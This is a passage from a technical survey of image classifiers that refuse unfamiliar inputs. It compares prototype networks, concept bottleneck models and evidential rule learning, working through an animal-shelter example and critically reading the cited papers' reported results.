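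Labelled examples of the new family helped more. Santillana used them as the extra training data for Outlier Exposure on UNSW. With the threshold still at 0.5, abstention on that family rose from 37.5% to 87.9%, and performance on the known classes fell very little. The same training left abstention on CIC at zero but raised the attack detector's average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.97. A family with labelled examples is no longer unknown, however, and with enough of them a developer could add it as a class.

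## Prototype networks that refuse when no known part is present

A threshold determines when the shelter's classifier refuses a photograph, but it doesn't give the staff a reason they can check. Prototype networks build their class scores from parts of the image, such as whiskers or a beak, so they could refuse a photograph because it shows none of the parts they have learned. PIP-Net does this. MGProto measures how well an image fits the known classes as a whole, and HPnet can give a broader answer, such as "novel vehicle", when none of its exact classes fits. All three develop ideas from ProtoPNet, which always names a class.

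### ProtoPNet's similarity scores

Chen and colleagues start from an ordinary convolutional network, which turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describes each patch with 128 to 512 features. A prototype is a list of features of the same length. ProtoPNet computes the squared distance $d^2$ between the prototype and every patch, and converts the distances into one similarity score:

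$$s = \max_{\text{patches}} \log \frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when a match is perfect. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.05 scores 3.0, and a squared distance of 9 scores 0.1. Max-pooling takes the maximum score, which keeps only the best-matching patch, so a whisker prototype gives the same score wherever the whiskers are in the photograph.

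The last layer computes a logit for each class as a weighted sum of the similarity scores. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between it and every other class. A later stage pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "it has no beak, so it is a cat". In the bird experiments, every species had ten prototypes. One photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.4 against a prototype of its wing, and both scores counted towards the species' logit.

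Training also shapes the features by rewarding the network when each image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class and penalising patches close to prototypes of other classes. Periodically, training replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so users can see a real picture of it. On birds, accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same network without prototypes.

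The similarity scores contain information about how unfamiliar an input is, but the final softmax discards part of it. Suppose the classifier of dogs, cats and birds has two prototypes per class, each with a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. A cat matches both cat prototypes at a squared distance of 0.05, a raccoon matches only the whisker prototype, and a house matches nothing. All the other squared distances are 9.

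| Photograph | Cat logit | Dog logit | Bird logit | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Raccoon | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| House | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

The raccoon has about half as much evidence for "cat" as the real cat does, but nearly the same probability. The house produces a tie, so ProtoPNet would predict whichever class had a prototype slightly closer to some patch of wall. A threshold on the probability would reject this house but not the raccoon. A threshold of 5 on the logit would reject both, but it would also reject a real cat whose ears were out of view.

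### PIP-Net's scoring sheet

PIP-Net removes the final softmax when it classifies an image, so all the class scores can be low at once. Its convolutional network computes one number per prototype for each image patch, without a separate list of features for each prototype. A softmax then turns the patch's numbers into shares that add up to one. A share of 0.9 for "whiskers" means the patch belongs almost entirely to the whisker prototype.

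The presence score $p_d$ of prototype $d$ is its largest share in any patch of the image, so it lies between 0 and 1. The score for class $k$ is then

$$o_k = \sum_d p_d\, w_{d,k} \qquad \text{with } w_{d,k} \ge 0$$

Because no weight is negative, a part can only add evidence for a class. Training also drives more than 99% of the weights to zero, which keeps the explanations short. *PIP-Net* reports 92.0% accuracy on a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, using 172 prototypes. A typical image activated four of them, two of which counted towards the predicted breed.

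The network learns its prototypes before it receives any class labels. Training makes two altered copies of each image, for example with different colours, and rewards the network for assigning matching patches to the same prototype. The loss for a pair of patches is $-\log(z' \cdot z'')$, where $z'$ and $z''$ are their lists of shares. It is zero only when both patches belong entirely to the same prototype. The network could make this loss zero by assigning every patch to one prototype, so a second loss requires every prototype to appear at least once in each batch of training images.

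When training adds the class labels, it needs probabilities, so it applies a softmax to the class scores after transforming them:

$$o = \log\left((pw)^2 + 1\right)$$

This rescaling leaves a score of zero at zero, but other common methods would interfere with refusal. Batch normalisation can give an absent part a nonzero score. Dividing by the length of the whole score vector keeps zeros but can enlarge scores that are nearly zero, and it makes the score for one part, such as an ear, depend on what else is in the picture.

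The transformation also helps to keep the weights sparse. If $s_k$ is the plain score of class $k$, the logarithm cancels the exponential in the softmax, and the training probability becomes

$$\frac{s_k^2 + 1}{\sum_j (s_j^2 + 1)}$$

For scores of (1.2, 6.5, 2.1), an ordinary softmax gives the second class a probability of 0.98, so reducing the other two scores would barely lower the training loss. The transformed version gives 0.85, so removing the weights that produce the 1.2 and the 2.1 can still lower the loss. At test time, PIP-Net reports the plain scores, without the logarithm or the softmax.

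This is how a small scoring sheet might look for three photographs at the shelter:

| Prototype | Weights | Presence in cat photo | In house photo | In raccoon photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | cat 4 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Pointed ear | cat 3, dog 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Floppy ear | dog 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beak | bird 6 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Plain surface | none | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| **Cat score** | | **6.0** | **0.23** | **5.0** |
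| **Dog score** | | **0.8** | **0.05** | **0.6** |
| **Bird score** | | **0** | **0.06** | **0** |

With a threshold of 4 for cats, the system accepts the cat and refuses the house. The sheet also shows that the system refuses the house because the photograph contains none of the parts that count towards a class. But the system accepts the raccoon as a cat, and its explanation, that the raccoon has whiskers and pointed ears, is true but incomplete. Adding a prototype for the black mask wouldn't help, because weights can't be negative, so the mask couldn't count against "cat".

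Real photographs rarely produce scores of exactly zero, so PIP-Net needs thresholds too. The tests used a separate threshold for each class, set to accept 95% of images from known classes. The network trained on pets then wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs; the earlier calculation used the bird figure. Networks trained on birds or cars wrongly accepted between 1.1% and 8.1% of images from the other collections.

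These tests use different domains, and a car has almost no parts in common with a cat. The pet network accepted about 14 times as many birds as cars, possibly because birds also have eyes and often sit on grass. An unknown breed of cat has nearly all the parts of a known one, so it would probably be much harder to refuse.

### Every patch has to belong to some prototype

PIP-Net can give every class a low score, but it cannot give every prototype a low share of a patch, because the shares always add up to one. Even a patch of brick wall must be divided among the prototypes. The system refused the house in the example because it assigned the house's patches to "plain surface", which had no weight for any class. Suppose most of the training cats were photographed indoors, and the network had learned a weight of 5 from "plain surface" to "cat". The house would then score $0.95 \times 5 + 0.23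 = 4.98$, and the system would accept it as a cat.

PIP-Net's patch softmax forces a choice among parts instead of classes, so it has the same weakness as the class softmax, which gave logits of (2, 0, −1) and (−8, −10, −11) identical probabilities. If those numbers were a patch's raw values for whiskers, pointed ear and plain surface, the whisker share would be 0.84 in both cases, even though the second patch matches nothing well.

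The network's chance of refusing depends on how many prototypes have no class weight and on whether unfamiliar patches match those prototypes. In the pet network, 172 of the 768 prototypes had a weight for some class. The other 596 could match an unfamiliar patch without adding evidence for any class. But training contains no unfamiliar images, so the network isn't trained to match their patches to those 596. Training also requires every prototype to appear in each batch, so none is reserved for unfamiliar things. And because the presence score is a maximum over a 26 by 26 grid, a single patch out of 676 can add strong evidence for a class.

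A PIP-Net that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant has learned a harmful weight of this kind, as Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) show in *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks. One of its "benign" prototypes is a coloured patch that appears in the training photographs only beside benign lesions. If such a patch appeared beside an unknown disease, it could therefore add evidence for "benign" and make PIP-Net less likely to refuse the photograph.

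### MGProto's measure of overall fit

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling*, return to prototypes with a position in feature space, so a patch can be far from all of them. They replace ProtoPNet's similarity score with a bell curve around each prototype, called a Gaussian. With the width they chose, its formula simplifies to

$$h = \max_{\text{patches}} e^{-\pi d^2}$$

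A perfect match scores 1, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 0.73, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.04. Each class has ten prototypes with importance weights $\pi_m$ that sum to one. The fit of image $x$ to class $c$ is the weighted average of its prototypes' scores:

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_m \pi_m h_m$$

If all the known classes are equally common, the overall fit is proportional to the sum over classes:

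$$p(x) \propto \sum_c p(x \mid c)$$

MGProto names a class by dividing $p(x \mid c)$ by this sum, which loses the overall level of fit, as softmax does. But it also compares the sum with a threshold and refuses the image when the sum is too low.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on 200 bird species. A photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow scores 0.891 for its own species, and the sum over all species is 2.43, so the network accepts it. A photograph of a Keeshond, a dog breed, scores only 0.057 for its best-matching bird species. The sum is 1.50, below the threshold, so the network refuses.

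The sums are closer than one might expect because 200 weak matches add up. Without the best-matching species, they would be 1.54 for the sparrow and 1.45 for the dog, so nearly all of the difference comes from that one species. The weak matches also limit the explanation. The illustration shows the prototypes of the two best-matching species, which for the dog account for less than 7% of the score behind the refusal. A user can learn that the closest species fitted badly, but the rest of the score comes from small contributions by 198 other species.

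On the pairs of collections that PIP-Net used, MGProto wrongly accepted fewer images every time:

| Trained on | Tested on | FPR95, PIP-Net | FPR95, MGProto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Birds | 12.9% | 8.0% |
| Pets | Cars | 0.9% | 0.08% |
| Birds | Pets | 8.1% | 7.6% |
| Birds | Cars | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| Cars | Pets | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Cars | Birds | 7.8% | 3.2% |

Wang and colleagues call PIP-Net's detection "still far from satisfactory". They attribute this to training that learns prototypes as single points, which they think represent a class too poorly to reveal unfamiliar inputs. The table supports their criticism better than their explanation, because MGProto also has an extra loss that improves its features, learns from less obvious parts of each object and uses a different refusal score. The experiments that remove these components one at a time measure accuracy and explanation quality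 but not refusal, so they don't show which change improved it.

MGProto's Gaussian prototypes are still somewhat like points because they all have the same fixed width. The network therefore doesn't learn, for example, that beaks vary little within a species while wings vary a lot. Several prototypes can together cover a class's variation, but this only partly answers the complaint from medical imaging that a prototype doesn't record how much its class varies.

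A broader comparison used CIFAR-10 as the known classes and images from five other collections as the unfamiliar ones. MGProto had an average FPR95 of 23.8%, compared with 59.0% for the largest softmax probability and 40.7% for energy. The best of twelve specialised methods reached 21.5%. MGProto did best of all on textures, at 12.3%, but accepted 28.6% of house numbers, compared with 9.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. GEM, a related method that uses a single Gaussian per class, averaged 25.6%. Wang and colleagues write that they greatly outperform GEM, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of under two points. The comparison does show that a network with prototypes can detect images from other collections about as well as leading methods without them.

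### New species instead of new domains

A better test for a case like the shelter's raccoon is to hold out some classes from a single collection. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) did this in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*. They trained ProtoPNet on 150 of the 200 bird species and used the distance from an image to its nearest prototype as the unfamiliarity score. The AUROC was 95.8% on pictures of house numbers but only 69.1% on the 50 remaining species.

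An ordinary classifier reached 79.3% on a hard group of new bird species in the cross-field tests described earlier. The ten-point gap is only a rough indication because the species and networks differed, but it does not suggest that prototypes make new species easier to detect.

The choice of score may explain part of the weak result. A new species of gull can have an ordinary gull's foot, and a score based on the nearest prototype then makes the whole bird look familiar. PIP-Net and MGProto combine several parts, so they might do better, but their main tests don't include new species or breeds. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues present the experiment as preliminary and caution that these distances may not fully reflect how well the prototypes separate known from unknown birds.

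### "Novel vehicle" as an answer

If a raccoon has most of the parts of a known animal, the parts may still support a less specific answer, such as "unknown mammal". The shelter's staff would know to fetch gloves and a cage from that answer, but not from "I do not know". *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (Hase, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes HPnet, a network built to give answers of this kind.

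HPnet arranges its classes in a tree. At the top, one set of prototypes separates vehicles from animals, weapons and other broad groups. Under "vehicle", a second set separates ambulances, pickups and sports cars. The two sets can therefore use different evidence. For example, one top-level vehicle prototype responds to wheels on both pickups and sports cars, which helps to identify a vehicle but not its type.

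For each group in the tree, a separate detector estimates whether an image belongs to one of the group's known classes or to a new one. The probability of "novel vehicle" is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{novel vehicle}) = P(\text{vehicle}) \times P(\text{novel} \mid \text{vehicle})$$

The main example is a photograph of a forklift, a type of vehicle absent from training. The strongest evidence for "vehicle" came from a prototype that matched the forklift's wheel, and the top four prototypes supplied 74% of the vehicle logit. HPnet gave "vehicle" a probability of 0.999. The detector then gave a probability of about 0.76 that the vehicle was not an ambulance, pickup or sports car. The product of the two probabilities was also about 0.76, so the answer was "novel vehicle".

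This was one of the successes. The same network classified 61% of forklift photographs as vehicles, and its detector for new vehicles was right 69% of the time on a test where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

HPnet chose the correct broad group for 62% of images across all the new classes, compared with 94% for images of known classes and about 17% for random guessing. An ordinary network, VGG-16, also reached 62% when Hase and colleagues added up its class probabilities within each broad group. The prototypes therefore made the broad answers easier to explain but did not change their accuracy.

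The detectors distinguished new classes from known ones with an accuracy of about 74%, where chance is 50%. Each detector is a simple classifier rather than a prototype model. It takes HPnet's logits as input and is trained on examples of other new classes. To test it on forklifts, for instance, Hase and colleagues trained it on taxis, tractors and mountain bikes. Like the extra "unknown" output, it therefore needs sample unknowns. A plain threshold on the largest probability needs none, but its accuracy was only 52%.

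The explanation is incomplete for the same reason. The wheel explains why the network classifies the forklift as a vehicle, but the judgement that it is a new kind of vehicle comes from a pattern in three logits. No prototype identifies the fork or the mast as the part that the known vehicles lack.

A broad answer can also mislead more than a refusal would. Revolvers were another new class, and HPnet recognised only 53% of them as weapons. It classified one as an "everyday object" with a probability of 0.992. Adding "novel" to that answer would not have warned anyone that the object was a gun, whereas "I do not know" might have led a person to check the photograph.

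### Whether prototypes mean what they appear to mean

When a network refuses an image because known parts are missing, the accuracy of that explanation depends on how well people have labeled the prototypes. If a prototype labeled "whiskers" actually responds to thin dark lines, it would be false to explain the acceptance of a wire fence photograph by the whiskers in it, and a lack of whiskers would be a poor reason to refuse a blurred cat.

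*PIP-Net* measured how often the ten best-matching patches for a prototype show the same part of a bird. PIP-Net averaged 93% with ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, and 65% with the older ResNet-50, while ProtoPNet averaged 46%. Wang and colleagues report 69% for MGProto with ResNet-50. The underlying network mattered at least as much as the choice between PIP-Net and MGProto.

A prototype with high purity on photographs of known birds may still respond to unrelated objects in other photographs. For example, a prototype that matches only beaks among birds could also match traffic cones. One of HPnet's ambulance prototypes seemed to represent text, or perhaps dark lines on a light background, and its best matches included patches from pictures of assault rifles and wine bottles. This may do little harm in HPnet, because the network uses the ambulance prototypes only to distinguish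 between vehicles. In a network without HPnet's tree of classes, the same prototype would count as evidence for an ambulance in any picture with writing in it.

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) retrained ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool (whose classes share prototypes) under the same conditions. PIP-Net had the highest accuracy on all four image datasets. Its prototypes also shifted least under noise, blur and small colour changes, and different prototypes matched clearly different places in an image. ProtoPNet's prototypes were much more alike, which suggests they represented general shapes and colours more than separate parts.

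ProtoPNet's decisions also involved far more prototypes than PIP-Net's. In an average bird photograph, 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes scored at least a tenth as high as the strongest one, compared with 68 for PIP-Net. An explanation that shows only the top five prototypes may therefore leave out much of what determined a ProtoPNet score.

The image regions behind PIP-Net's prototypes overlapped the background more than ProtoPNet's did, and ProtoPool's overlapped it most. This matters for refusal because a background prototype that has a class weight can cause errors like the house that scored as a cat. Without a class weight, it is harmless. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are natural candidates for shared prototypes because they occur with many classes. They ran PIP-Net with a 7 by 7 grid of patches instead of its usual finer grid, so the original design may focus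 better on the object.

Chen and colleagues proposed removing ProtoPNet's background prototypes automatically after training. When Schlinge and colleagues tried this on bird images, it removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes, and the overlap with the background hardly changed. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

People can misread a prototype even when it shows the right object. Elhadri and colleagues note that a similarity score doesn't show whether two patches match in colour, shape or texture. In their example, ProtoTree, a decision tree that checks for one prototype at each branch, gave scores between 0.96 and 0.99 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person. They also report that retraining the same kind of network can produce different prototypes, so two systems with similar accuracy could give different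 reasons for the same refusal. They add that prototype networks often produce overconfident estimates on unfamiliar data.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found similar mismatches by inspecting individual cases. A ProtoPNet prototype that showed the skis of a snowmobile also matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles. When they cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, two of the three nearest prototypes belonged to other species.

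They also ran a user study with 15 people and ten classes of ordinary objects. Participants who saw only a class's prototypes named the class correctly 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% of the time with ProtoTree. But they rated only 27% of the ProtoPNet prototypes and 20% of the ProtoTree ones as entirely useful for identifying the class. ProtoPNet's high score is less impressive than it looks, because participants chose among only ten quite different classes, and one clear picture of a snowmobile would be enough to identify that class.

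The study involved only known classes. The separate test with 50 held-out bird species had no participants, so it is still unclear whether seeing the nearest prototypes would help a person judge a refusal or notice that the network should have refused.

A scoring sheet makes some of these faults easier to repair. If the staff notice that "plain surface" counts towards "cat", a developer can set that weight to zero, and PIP-Net will refuse the house again. Elhadri and colleagues also describe methods that retrain the network so it doesn't relearn a prototype a user has rejected. They warn that such feedback can lower accuracy when the network's useful features don't match what people expect. Such feedback also wouldn't help with the raccoon, because whiskers and pointed ears are good evidence for a cat and nobody would want to remove them.

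## Refusing through named concepts and rules

A concept bottleneck model uses attributes named in advance, whereas a prototype starts as an image patch that people then have to interpret. The model's detector estimates the probability of each attribute, and its head turns those estimates into a class. Such a model could explain a refusal in words the shelter's staff already use, provided that the detector is right about the attributes of animals that were absent from its training data.

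### Attributes that fit no known class

Suppose someone brings a bat to the shelter. The detector finds fur, pointed ears and wings, but no feathers or beak. In the head, fur adds 3 to the logits of cat and dog, pointed ears add 2 to cat, and wings add 4 to bird. The logits for cat, dog and bird are then 5, 3 and 4, and softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A blurred photograph could give similar probabilities, but here none of the attributes is in doubt.

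The model would give a better reason for refusing if it compared the whole list of attributes with those of the known classes. Cats have no wings and birds have no fur, so it could report "fur and wings, which no known class has together", and a reader would probably think of a bat.

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) describes a model that makes this kind of comparison. It learns a centre for each class in the space of attributes and refuses any input that is too far from every centre. It also redraws the image from the attributes and some unnamed factors, and refuses if the result differs too much from the original. Both limits are set so that 95% of the training examples pass. After training on handwritten 4s and 5s, the model refused about 85% of the other digits. In one illustration, a 3 was too far from both centres, while an 8 failed the redrawing test. Breaking a distance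 down by attribute can show what was unusual about an input, but a failed redrawing shows only that the model missed something.

Other designs give different kinds of answer. *Multi-Attribute Open Set Recognition* (2022) applies a threshold to each attribute, so a system could report an unknown fur colour while recognising the shape of the ears. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026), which deals with finding objects in pictures, separates attributes that identify one class from those that several classes share, and uses the shared ones to discover unknown objects. In *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (2022), a model that is unsure of the attributes withholds them but still gives a label, so a bat would get a wrong label with no reason given.

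All these methods depend on the concept vocabulary. If it has no attribute such as "black mask", a network may still classify a raccoon as a cat.

### FERL's rules and the mass on ignorance

In August 2026, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, introduced a head made of rules that can apply to a degree. Their method, FERL (Fast Evidential Rule Learning), grows a decision tree with soft branches. An ordinary tree might split animals at a whisker probability of 0.5, so that 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite branches. FERL divides an animal between both branches when its value $x$ is close to the cut $\theta$. The share that goes to the "low" branch is

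$$\mu = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{\theta + h - x}{2h}\right)\right)$$

and the rest goes to the "high" branch. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $h = 0.1$, a whisker probability of 0.56 sends 20% of the animal to "low" and 80% to "high". To choose these values, FERL finds the best cut in many random resamples of the training data. It uses the median cut as $\theta$ and makes $h$ proportional to the spread of the cuts, so the band is wide where the data leave the cut uncertain.

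Each path to a leaf of the tree is a fuzzy rule, such as "if it has whiskers and pointed ears, then it is a cat". The rule's firing strength $\phi$ is the product of the degrees to which its conditions hold. If the whisker condition holds to a degree of 0.8 and the ear condition to a degree of 0.9, $\phi$ is 0.72.

Each leaf also stores the class distribution $p(c)$ of the training examples that reached it. A rule then divides one unit of belief, called mass, between the classes and a general "any of them", which represents ignorance:

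$$m(c) = \phi\, p(c) \qquad m(\Theta) = 1 - \phi$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of all known classes. FERL keeps every class whose mass is at least the largest class mass minus the ignorance. If only one class remains, FERL outputs that class, and if all classes remain, it abstains.

Suppose the only classes are cat and dog, and a single rule with the distribution (0.9, 0.1) fires with strength 0.2. Cat gets a mass of 0.18, dog gets 0.02, and the remaining 0.80 goes to ignorance. The threshold for keeping a class is 0.18 − 0.80 = −0.62, so both classes pass and the model abstains. If the rule fires with strength 0.95, the masses are 0.855, 0.095 and 0.05. The threshold is now 0.805, so only cat passes and the model answers "cat". With this distribution, the model switches from abstaining to answering at a firing strength of about 0.56.

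When several rules fire, FERL combines them with Dempster's rule, which treats them as independent pieces of evidence:

$$\tilde m(\Theta) = \prod_o (1 - \phi_o) \qquad \tilde m(c) = \prod_o \bigl(1 - \phi_o + \phi_o p_o(c)\bigr) - \tilde m(\Theta)$$

It then divides each mass by the total. Suppose a blurred photograph of a small animal fires two rules at 0.5 each, with distributions of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0) for cat, dog and bird. Cat and dog each get a mass of 0.34, bird gets zero, and ignorance gets 0.31. The bar is 0.03, so FERL answers "cat or dog". This answer is more informative than a plain refusal because it rules out a bird.

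Rules in the same tree are not independent, which affects how often the model abstains. In tests on 30 tabular datasets, combining every node of a deep tree reduced the average ignorance to 0.07%, and the model gave a single class for 99.9% of inputs. Combining only the leaves left an average ignorance of 23%, and the model gave a single class for 74% of inputs. Its answer included the right class 92% of the time, compared with 81% when every node was combined. The deep version of FERL therefore uses only the leaves.

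*A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (2025) describes an earlier fuzzy classifier that also assigned leftover belief to ignorance. In the FERL comparison, a classifier of this type needed an average of 1,483 rules, while deep FERL used 143.

### Why the rules still fire for a raccoon

The firing strengths of the leaves add up to one when an input is within the range of the training data. FERL lowers the firing strength when a feature falls outside the training range for that part of the tree, so a total of only 0.2 means that some value was out of range. On seven tabular datasets with inputs far outside the training range, this reduction raised the AUROC of the ignorance score from 23% to 99%, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary inputs.

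Attribute probabilities in a concept bottleneck always lie between 0 and 1, so an input has little room to fall out of range. A raccoon, for example, stays within range. It has clear whiskers and pointed ears, so the cat rule fires at full strength and the mass on ignorance is zero. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez acknowledge that ignorance is uninformative for such near-OOD inputs.

Their solution is a second score, which checks the attributes that a rule did not use. For each node $o$, FERL records the average $\mu_{o,j}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{o,j}$ of every attribute $j$ that does not appear on the path to that node. The distance for a new input is

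$$D_o(x) = \sum_{j \,\notin\, \text{path}(o)} \frac{(x_j - \mu_{o,j})^2}{\sigma_{o,j}^2}$$

and the final score averages these distances, with more weight on the nodes that fired more strongly. This is a Mahalanobis distance without the correlations, computed for each rule instead of each class.

Suppose the cat rule uses only whiskers and ears, and the vocabulary also includes "black mask", which the detector learned from pugs. Among training animals that reached the cat leaf, the probability of a black mask averaged 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The raccoon's probability is 0.85, which is eight standard deviations above the average and adds 64 to the distance. A ringed tail at 3.5 standard deviations adds 12, and an ordinary body size adds 0.25. The model could report, "This matches the rule for cats, but a black mask and a ringed tail are unusual for them."

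The score is a plain sum, so these contributions show exactly how it was computed. The experiments measured how well the score detects new classes, but they did not test whether the named attributes correctly describe the animal or whether the names help anyone.

### Tests with held-out classes

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested the second score on CUB-200, which has photographs of 200 bird species, and AwA2, which has photographs of 50 kinds of animal described by 85 attributes. They divided the classes into five groups and removed one group at a time before training the detector and the head. They used validation images of the remaining classes to set a threshold. The competing scores, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance, used the same attribute probabilities.

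| Dataset | Score | AUROC | Unseen-class images rejected | Reported FPR95 | Rejection implied by the usual FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | FERL | 68.2% | 10.2% | 82.3% | 17.7% |
| CUB-200 | Mahalanobis | 70.2% | 13.5% | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| CUB-200 | Nearest neighbour | 70.5% | 13.6% | 74.3% | 25.7% |
| AwA2 | FERL | 86.2% | 57.2% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| AwA2 | Mahalanobis | 88.0% | 56.2% | 54.2% | 45.8% |
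| AwA2 | Nearest neighbour | 88.2% | 53.2% | 54.3% | 45.7% |

On birds, FERL accepted about nine in ten images of unseen species. The distance scores did only slightly better, so much of the difficulty probably comes from the attribute probabilities that all three scores share. FERL's AUROC is close to the 69.1% that ProtoPNet reached on 50 held-out bird species, although the tests differed. The AwA2 results are much better, but that detector started from a network trained on ImageNet. ImageNet contains many animals, so some of the "unseen" ones may have influenced the detector's features.

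The last two columns, FPR95 and the rejection rate, should add up to 100% if FPR95 has its usual meaning and both use the same threshold. For FERL, they add up to 133% on AwA2 and 92.5% on CUB-200.

FPR95 may have the opposite meaning here. The paper does not define it, but if unseen classes count as the positives, FPR95 is the share of *known* images refused when the threshold catches 95% of *unseen* ones. The two columns then describe different thresholds and need not add up to a fixed total. The paper's precision-recall measure does treat unseen classes as the positives, and FERL leads on both that measure and the rejection rate for AwA2. The threshold might instead have shifted between the validation and test images, but that explanation is more complicated. The threshold would have to be too strict on AwA2 and too loose on CUB-200, and the shift on AwA2 would have to be much larger for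 FERL than for the distance scores.

If this explanation is right, the choice of score depends on the threshold. A shelter that can refuse only about 5% of known animals would catch roughly as many unseen ones with FERL as with the distance scores. If it had to catch 95% of unseen animals, it would refuse about 76% of the known ones with FERL and about 54% with Mahalanobis distance.

Rules were also somewhat less accurate on known birds. FERL labelled 65.2% of CUB-200 images correctly, compared with 70.7% for logistic regression, a head that adds up weighted attributes. When logistic regression was limited to as many attributes as FERL, its accuracy fell to 58.1%. Its advantage came from using many attributes, so a short list of its largest weights would leave out much of what decided the class.

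### Abstaining when equally accurate models disagree

A system can also refuse to answer when several good models give different answers. An earlier method, *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024), carries the uncertainty about each attribute through to the class and abstains when the result is too uncertain. However, it uses only one model, whose attribute predictions may all depend on the same flawed interpretation of the image.

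*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten models instead. The Rashomon set is all models that perform nearly as well as a reference model, and a "slice" is a small, varied sample of that set. The ten models share one frozen network, and each adds its own small set of trainable weights. Training reduces the loss of the worst model and rewards differences between the models' attribute predictions.

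The models reach the same answers in different ways. One recognised beavers mainly by what they lack, such as stripes and the ability to fly, while another relied on their size and chewing teeth. When the researchers reversed five attributes in photographs of tigers, accuracy fell by between 0 and 99.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

To decide whether to abstain, the system adds up the weights of the models that predict each class. If the leading class's total falls below a threshold, the system asks an expert about one attribute. It then gives each model a new weight proportional to $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the model's loss on the attributes the expert has confirmed. It repeats this until the leading class reaches the threshold or it reaches the limit on questions.

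Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and six models predict "cat" while four predict "dog". The system asks whether the animal has pointed ears, and the expert says yes. If $L$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, each model's new weight is proportional to the probability it gave to the expert's answer. If the cat models gave that answer a probability of 0.9 and the dog models 0.3, the share for "cat" rises from 0.60 to $5.4/(5.4 + 1.2) = 0.82$, and the system answers "cat".

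Feng and colleagues tested this on beavers and on dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth. Compared with a single model and with ten separately trained ones, the slice answered more cases, asked fewer questions and was more accurate on the cases it answered. But both were known classes. If the animal in the example were a raccoon, the expert's true answer would make the system more confident that it was a cat, because the answer only shifts weight between models, and every model must choose a known class. If all ten models first predicted "cat", the system wouldn't ask anything.

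Questions about attributes are also most useful when the attributes are easier to identify than the class. A dermatologist may be able to confirm the colour of a growth before being sure of the diagnosis, but a shelter worker who can see an animal's ears can also see that it is a raccoon.

Disagreement can also indicate what to do next. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) measures how much several detectors of the same attribute disagree. It separately uses disagreement among human annotators to estimate how ambiguous the image is. When only the detectors disagree, the system recommends collecting more training data. When only the image is ambiguous, it sends the case to a person. When the detectors disagree and the image is ambiguous, it abstains.

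### Leakage and misfiring detectors

The main objection to all these methods is that an attribute called "whiskers" may not mean whiskers. A detector might output 0.97 for the whiskers of cats and 0.91 for those of dogs. Both values indicate that whiskers are present, but the head can use the difference to tell the classes apart. This is called concept leakage because the detector's outputs contain information about the class that the true attributes do not.

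Marconato and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a detector learned only the attributes "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a simple classifier then used its outputs to sort the other digits into odd and even. Those outputs should have been useless, but they leaked enough information for the classifier to be right about 64% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With GlanceNets, the classifier was right about 51% of the time. However, the researchers replaced every refusal with a random guess, so refusing 85% of the digits would have removed most of the leakage by itself.

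Two months before introducing FERL, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested how common the problem is. For *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, they trained five models separately and then paired each detector with the heads of the others. Accuracy should change little after a swap if a concept such as "whiskers" means the same thing in every model, but it should collapse if a detector and its head have developed a meaning that only they share.

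Accuracy on CUB-200 hardly changed, falling from 70.7% to 70.2%, and all 112 attribute detectors were well above chance. The researchers then trained models on artificial pictures of coloured shapes, giving the attribute labels less weight. At one hundredth of the normal weight, the detected attributes agreed with the true ones only 51.6% of the time, which is about chance level. Task accuracy did not reveal this, because each model still classified 99.6% of pictures correctly with its own head. With another model's head, accuracy was 20.5%.

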